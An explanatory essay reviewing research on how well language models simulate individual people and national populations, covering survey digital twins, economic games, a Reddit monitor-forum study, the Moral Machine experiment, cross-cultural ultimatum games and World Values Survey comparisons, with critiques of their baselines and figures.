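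Tests suggest that newer models still simulate people inaccurately when given little information about them. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and measured how strongly the simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were correlated. GPT-6.1-Sol, which they tested in October 2026, produced the largest distortions. Its simulated people's opinions were 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party membership explained 7.6 times as much of the variation as it does among real people.

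It isn't clear that the newer model's abilities caused this. Bang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol on only one survey, with little time to reason, and had it answer all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other. But Park and colleagues found something similar when they gave models only demographics. The older GPT-4o reproduced most of the spread in people's answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 produced a noticeably narrower one. The newer model did better with detailed information, so good data may become more valuable as models improve.

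Real people are less predictable than their party membership suggests. A strong Republican who has spent years caring for a disabled veteran may want far more public spending on health care than most of her party. Bang and colleagues tried to reproduce such differences by giving each simulated person random but lasting disagreements with their party. This brought the pattern of opinions closer to a real population's. But it can't predict a particular Republican's views, because the disagreements are random and not based on her own answers.

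These errors matter even when researchers only want to measure public opinion. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. It is easier to predict the direction of a difference between groups than its size. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 identified the direction of about 81% of differences between groups after seeing a few examples.

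### Choices with money at stake

Many questions in the General Social Survey ask for facts or opinions, and people lose nothing by answering carelessly. Park and colleagues' economic games are a better test of revealed preference, because players' choices affected how much money they received. In one game, a player decides how to split a sum of money with someone else.

The table shows the average gap between a predicted choice and the real one, where 1 is the whole range of possible choices.

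| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.39 |
| The average choice, for everybody | 0.28 |
| Claude, with demographics | 0.27 |
| Claude, with interviews and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, with interviews and survey answers | 0.24 |
| The person's own choice two weeks later | 0.21 |

Two hours of conversation and a long questionnaire did not improve Claude's predictions. Its simulated players tended to choose whatever would earn them the most money, even when the real person had been more generous or trusting. The fine-tuned model had a smaller average error, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everybody and overestimated their generosity.

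Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money is involved. That fits other evidence that people overstate what they would pay and give AI agents incomplete instructions. Records of what people have done might help more, as they did in Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries. An agent that decides how much of someone's money to give to charity should probably look at their past donations before it reads a two-hour interview about their life.

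### An 88% success rate with customers

Some studies report much better results for shopping. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built twins of active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. Each twin used GPT-5.1 and could search up to 1,000 of the person's posts and comments. The researchers report that the twins predicted people's preferences with 87.73% accuracy.

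To test the twins, the researchers found 163 reviews in which 85 people compared two versions of a feature, such as two types of screen, and said which they preferred. Each twin then chose between the same two versions using only what the person had written before that review, so the answer in the review was not available to it. But someone who prefers one type of screen may have said so many times before, and some predictions may therefore have required little more than finding an earlier statement of the same opinion.

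The researchers compared the result only with the 50% expected from random guessing. They did not report how often the more popular version would have been the right answer. If nine out of ten people prefer the faster of two refresh rates, a program that always picks the faster one will be right about that feature 90% of the time without reading any posts. Xuan and colleagues describe a twin that correctly predicted a user's preference for a lower resolution over 4K, which suggests that the twins sometimes did more than predict the popular choice, but a few such examples can't show how often this happened.

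The reported numbers also don't agree. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73%, which corresponds to 143 correct answers, but it lists 149 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, which would be 91.4%. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked the Reddit users to make the choices their twins made, and that a separate test is needed to tell whether the twins reproduce those users' preferences.

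Other claims about digital twins have a similar weakness. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that used language models in place of people and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported how well participants' average answer to each question would have done as a prediction.

When researchers do include such comparisons, social media posts can be much less informative. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini et al., 2026) gave GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality test as those people. It compared the results with typical scores in the population and with the models' answers without the posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. However, those models are old, and it is harder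 to answer a personality test from Facebook posts than to answer a question about monitors from posts on a monitor forum.

Xuan and colleagues could run a similar check on their 163 comparisons without recruiting anyone. They could ask GPT-5.1 the same questions with no posts, then with another user's posts, and compare both results with the most popular answer. They already report that twins without access to the posts gave similar answers for everybody, but they don't report how many of those answers were right.

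## Moral choices across countries

The largest tests of digital twins simulated Americans, so they can't show whether a model would predict people elsewhere equally well. Moral choices are a good place to check for less accurate predictions. Culture explained only 6% of the variance in how people ranked smells, but it could matter much more to whether someone would save a child before a grandparent.

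### Forty million decisions about a car

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to collect 39.6 million decisions about self-driving car dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. If it carries straight on, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

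The website varied nine features of the dilemmas, including the characters' age, sex and number, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For each feature, they measured how much more likely players were to spare one kind of character than its opposite. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, which means that when choosing between a young group and an old one, they spared the young about three times in four.

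Players also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Their preferences for women, athletes and executives were weaker. Nearly half a million players reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any preference or changed one by as much as 10 percentage points.

Countries differed more noticeably. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and used a program to group those with similar preferences.

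| Group | Examples | How it differs from the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Closer to the middle on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

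These groups differ in how strongly they hold their preferences, but the grouping shows little about how large the differences are, because the researchers first rescaled each preference so that all nine varied equally across countries. If countries' preference for pedestrians over passengers ranged from 8 to 12 points, and their preference for the young ranged from 20 to 70, the two would count equally in the grouping.

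The differences correlate with countries' culture, economy and institutions. Players in individualistic countries cared more about saving the larger number, and players in more unequal countries favoured people of high status more strongly. Players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. The further a country was from the United States culturally, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differed from Americans' (correlation of 0.49).

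This is reassuring, because the players chose to take part and don't represent their countries. They had internet access and were interested enough in self-driving cars to use a website about them. A student in Jakarta who plays the game may have more in common with a student in Toronto than with a rice farmer in Java, so the data may understate how much countries differ. The choices also had no consequences for the players.

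### Dividing real money in 15 societies

Joseph Henrich and colleagues avoided both problems in experiments published in 2001. They visited 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers and had people play the ultimatum game for stakes worth roughly a day's wages or more. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

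A proposer who expects the other player to care only about money should offer almost nothing. No society's average offer was that low, but the averages varied widely, from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. A model that had learned only from university students, who typically offer about 44%, would be off by 18 percentage points for the Machiguenga and 14 for the Lamalera whale hunters.

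The Machiguenga almost always accepted low offers, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues connect these refusals to a local custom in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation.

How much a society's people traded in markets and how much they gained by working with people outside their families together explained about 68% of the differences in average offers between societies. Individual characteristics such as age and sex explained little. The 68% is a rough figure, because there were only 15 societies and the researchers ranked them on these two factors themselves. But it suggests that someone could make a reasonable guess about another society's average offer from how its people earn a living.

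### How much lies between countries

Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that about 8% of the variation in answers to the World Values Survey is between neighbouring countries and the rest is within them. Countries that are farther apart presumably differ more.

Countries' average opinions can differ a lot even when nationality accounts for only 8% of the variance. For example, it accounts for 8% when the averages of two equally large countries differ by 0.57 standard deviations on a rating scale. A government could therefore be badly wrong if it assumed that its citizens had the same average opinions as their neighbours, even though knowing one citizen's nationality would help a program very little in guessing her opinion.

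Researchers disagree about how to interpret such figures. Some stress that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others consider nations more important than demographic differences within them, according to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026). Knowing someone's demographics as well as their country still leaves most of the variation unexplained. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such characteristics usually explained less than 10% of the variance in how people labelled texts.

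### Whose answers models give by default

In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also describes a 2024 study by Yan Tao and colleagues, who asked several GPT models ten such questions and found that their default answers reflected western European values.

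Wightman and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 47 questions from the European Social Survey. They avoided the World Values Survey because models have very likely seen its questions and published results. They compared each model's usual answers with those of 50,116 people in Europe and Israel. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and from more western countries. A person's country explained about as much of this agreement as 15 social characteristics combined, and country and characteristics together explained much more than either alone.

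Average agreement also differed between the models, at 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two models of the same generation can therefore differ considerably in whose opinions their answers match, so it is risky to generalize about "AI" from one model.

### Dilemmas in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2024) tested 19 models on dilemmas based on the Moral Machine, translated into 107 languages. It calculated how often each model followed each of six preferences, such as sparing the young, and measured the straight-line distance between the model's six figures and people's. This distance can range from 0 to 2.45. Only three models had a distance below 0.6, equivalent to being off by about 24 percentage points on every preference.

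GPT-4o mini did worst, mostly because its answers were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it spared humans over pets every time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in an earlier study, where larger models shared people's average preferences but exaggerated them.

The distance measure penalizes this fault heavily. Suppose that 75% of people in a country would spare the young. A model that always spares the young and a model that tosses a coin would both be off by 25 percentage points, even though the first would correctly predict 75% of individual choices and the second only 50%.

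Jin and colleagues found no clear disadvantage for less widely spoken languages. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a distance of 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

Larger models tend to match average human preferences more closely. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with worldwide preferences and found that a model ten times the size was typically about 21% closer. At that rate, a model would have to be a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. But a model could match the worldwide average perfectly and still miss the differences between countries, for example by giving identical answers for Japan and Brazil.

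*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, with seven freely downloadable models and 20 countries. Giving Phi-4 a paragraph about a country's values hardly changed its average distance from that country's people, which went from 0.454 to 0.452. The researchers then had each model answer as four people from the country, three of different ages and one representing the whole population. They combined the four answers and moved each new combined answer towards the model's earlier answers for that country. This reduced Phi-4's distance to 0.346, and the reductions across the seven models ranged from 3% to 24%.

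Most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from information about the country. Giving two other models the profile of the wrong country raised the distance by at most about 0.02. Averaging several answers makes a model less extreme, which lowers the distance even if the model has learned nothing about the country. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance fell by 21%, but the model's six preferences still didn't correlate with people's.

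Predicting the worldwide human average for every country would be a useful baseline. It might be hard to beat, as the item mean was for digital twins, because the main preferences are in the same direction in nearly every country. The models in this test were also much less capable than the best available in 2026.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

Tao and colleagues found that naming a country brought the models' answers closer to those of its people for more than 70% of countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), seven of eight models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, moved closer to the named country's culture. They had trouble with Japan and China, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek made two of the eight.

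How the country is named also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey for 13 countries. The table shows the average gap between a model's answer and the distribution of people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Asked in English, no country named | Told to answer as a person from the country | Told to predict a person from the country |
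|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it made no real difference. Asking in the country's own language without naming the country brought Gemini's answers slightly closer to people's answers and moved the other three models' answers slightly further away. Gemini's results are less comparable because it gave a usable prediction only 79% of the time.

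A gap of 0.27 is hard to judge, because each model gave one answer to each question and people gave many. If 62% of Kenyans answer yes to a question and 38% answer no, a model that answers yes has a gap of 0.38, the smallest possible with a single answer. The gap for each country's most common answer would show how much the models could improve. It is clearer that naming a country changes a model's answers more than it corrects them. When GPT-5.4 had to predict people's answers, its answers changed by 0.26 on average but ended up only 0.07 closer to people's.

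The models improved most on religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, and had more difficulty with democracy and trust in institutions. They may be relying on countries' reputations, and a country is probably better known for its religion than for its trust in the courts. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were all close to the middle of the scale, which understated how much countries differ. Models can also exaggerate differences between groups, as digital twins did when they stereotyped people. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite evidence that giving a model a person's demographics changes its moral choices more than those characteristics change people's choices.

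### When the format matters more than the country

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that surveys of this kind measure anything stable. They asked five models 180 questions about values and changed only trivial features, such as whether the answers ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical spread between countries. A researcher might therefore conclude that a model resembles Germans when the options run one way and Indians when they are reversed.

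Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o showed such a ranking when it had to favour one side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

This is a strong objection to any study that uses a single format, and it probably still applies. The models Khan and colleagues tested are old, but newer models tested by Wedgwood and colleagues also changed their answers substantially when only the framing changed. Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging over formats. Jin's and Dao-Sy's teams presented each dilemma with the options in both orders, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses ten versions of its instructions. People's answers also depend on wording, as the disease experiment showed, so a fair comparison would give people the same variations.

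Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer as people from 15 countries. With a standard instruction, the gap between the models' answers and people's was about six times the gap between countries. This comparison disadvantages the models, because a country's figures summarise many people's answers. A real Egyptian who answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" to most questions would also be far from the Egyptian average. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and models may be consistent in some narrower circumstances.

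### Missing data or a limit of learning?

If a model predicts a country's moral choices badly, it may have had too little evidence about that country. A model can in principle learn a country's average choices. Anyone with the Moral Machine data can look up how often Brazilian players spared the young, and a model trained on those choices could learn the same figure.

Some results suggest that more data would help. When Khan and colleagues used people's real answers to half of the questions to improve the models' instructions and add examples, the models' distance from people fell from about six times the distance between countries to about twice that distance. Part of this gain may have come from learning to give less extreme answers. Dao-Sy and colleagues' method, which builds its simulated people from the World Values Survey, did worse than simpler methods on a test about the Middle East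 and North Africa. The survey had no data for half of the countries in that test.

Other results suggest that models have information they don't use. GPT-5.4 matched Jordanians' choices better when asked to predict them than when asked to answer as a Jordanian. Jin and colleagues also modified four models to stop them from refusing sensitive questions, and the modified models' choices were closer to people's. Companies train chatbots to avoid ranking lives by sex or status, so some of the mismatch with human players is probably deliberate.

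The results for Luxembourgish suggest that the amount of text in a language matters less than one might expect. This is weak evidence, because a model can translate the question and answer it much as it would in English.

More data about a country can't remove every error. We can't tell from it which Brazilians would spare the old, and it can go out of date. Awad and colleagues expected that people's preferences might change once self-driving cars had killed real people. For a society that nobody has studied, a model has to extrapolate from others, which it could do using Henrich and colleagues' two facts about trade and cooperation.

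### When people care who made it

People sometimes value a thing because a human made or provides it. The Swansea University study *Emotion, Cultural Valuation of Being Human and AI Services* argues that AI can't satisfy this preference and that prediction algorithms can't make up for its absence from their data.

In the experiment, 974 people rated four pieces of music, which stood in for services. They rated all four again after learning that an AI system had composed two of them. An earlier analysis had found that people lowered their ratings of the AI pieces and raised their ratings of the human ones.

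The Swansea researchers tried to predict the ratings of the AI pieces from 19 variables, such as each listener's age, income and opinion of the melody. They used a random forest and the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. Both methods predicted the second ratings less accurately than the first. The random forest's error rose by 0.015 for one piece and 0.024 for the other. The researchers conclude that the 19 variables don't capture how much each listener values human authorship, and that a more sophisticated algorithm can't compensate for this.

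The omission is a plausible explanation. If every listener had marked the AI pieces down by one point, a model fitted to the second ratings could have predicted one point less for everyone. The worse fit suggests that some listeners minded much more than others, and that their age, income and taste in melodies didn't predict which ones. However, second ratings might be harder to predict even when listeners learn nothing about the composer. A group that rated the music twice without learning who wrote it would show how much of the difference this explains. The study also has no data on listeners' ethnicity, so it can't show whether the value they place on human authorship differs between cultures.

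An omitted variable is a gap in the data. The researchers could have asked people beforehand how they felt about music composed by AI, or recorded how they reacted to an earlier AI piece, and an algorithm could have learned from the responses. An algorithm could also predict how much people want something it can't provide. For example, a hotel chain's software could learn from past bookings which guests will pay extra for a human receptionist, even though it can't be one.
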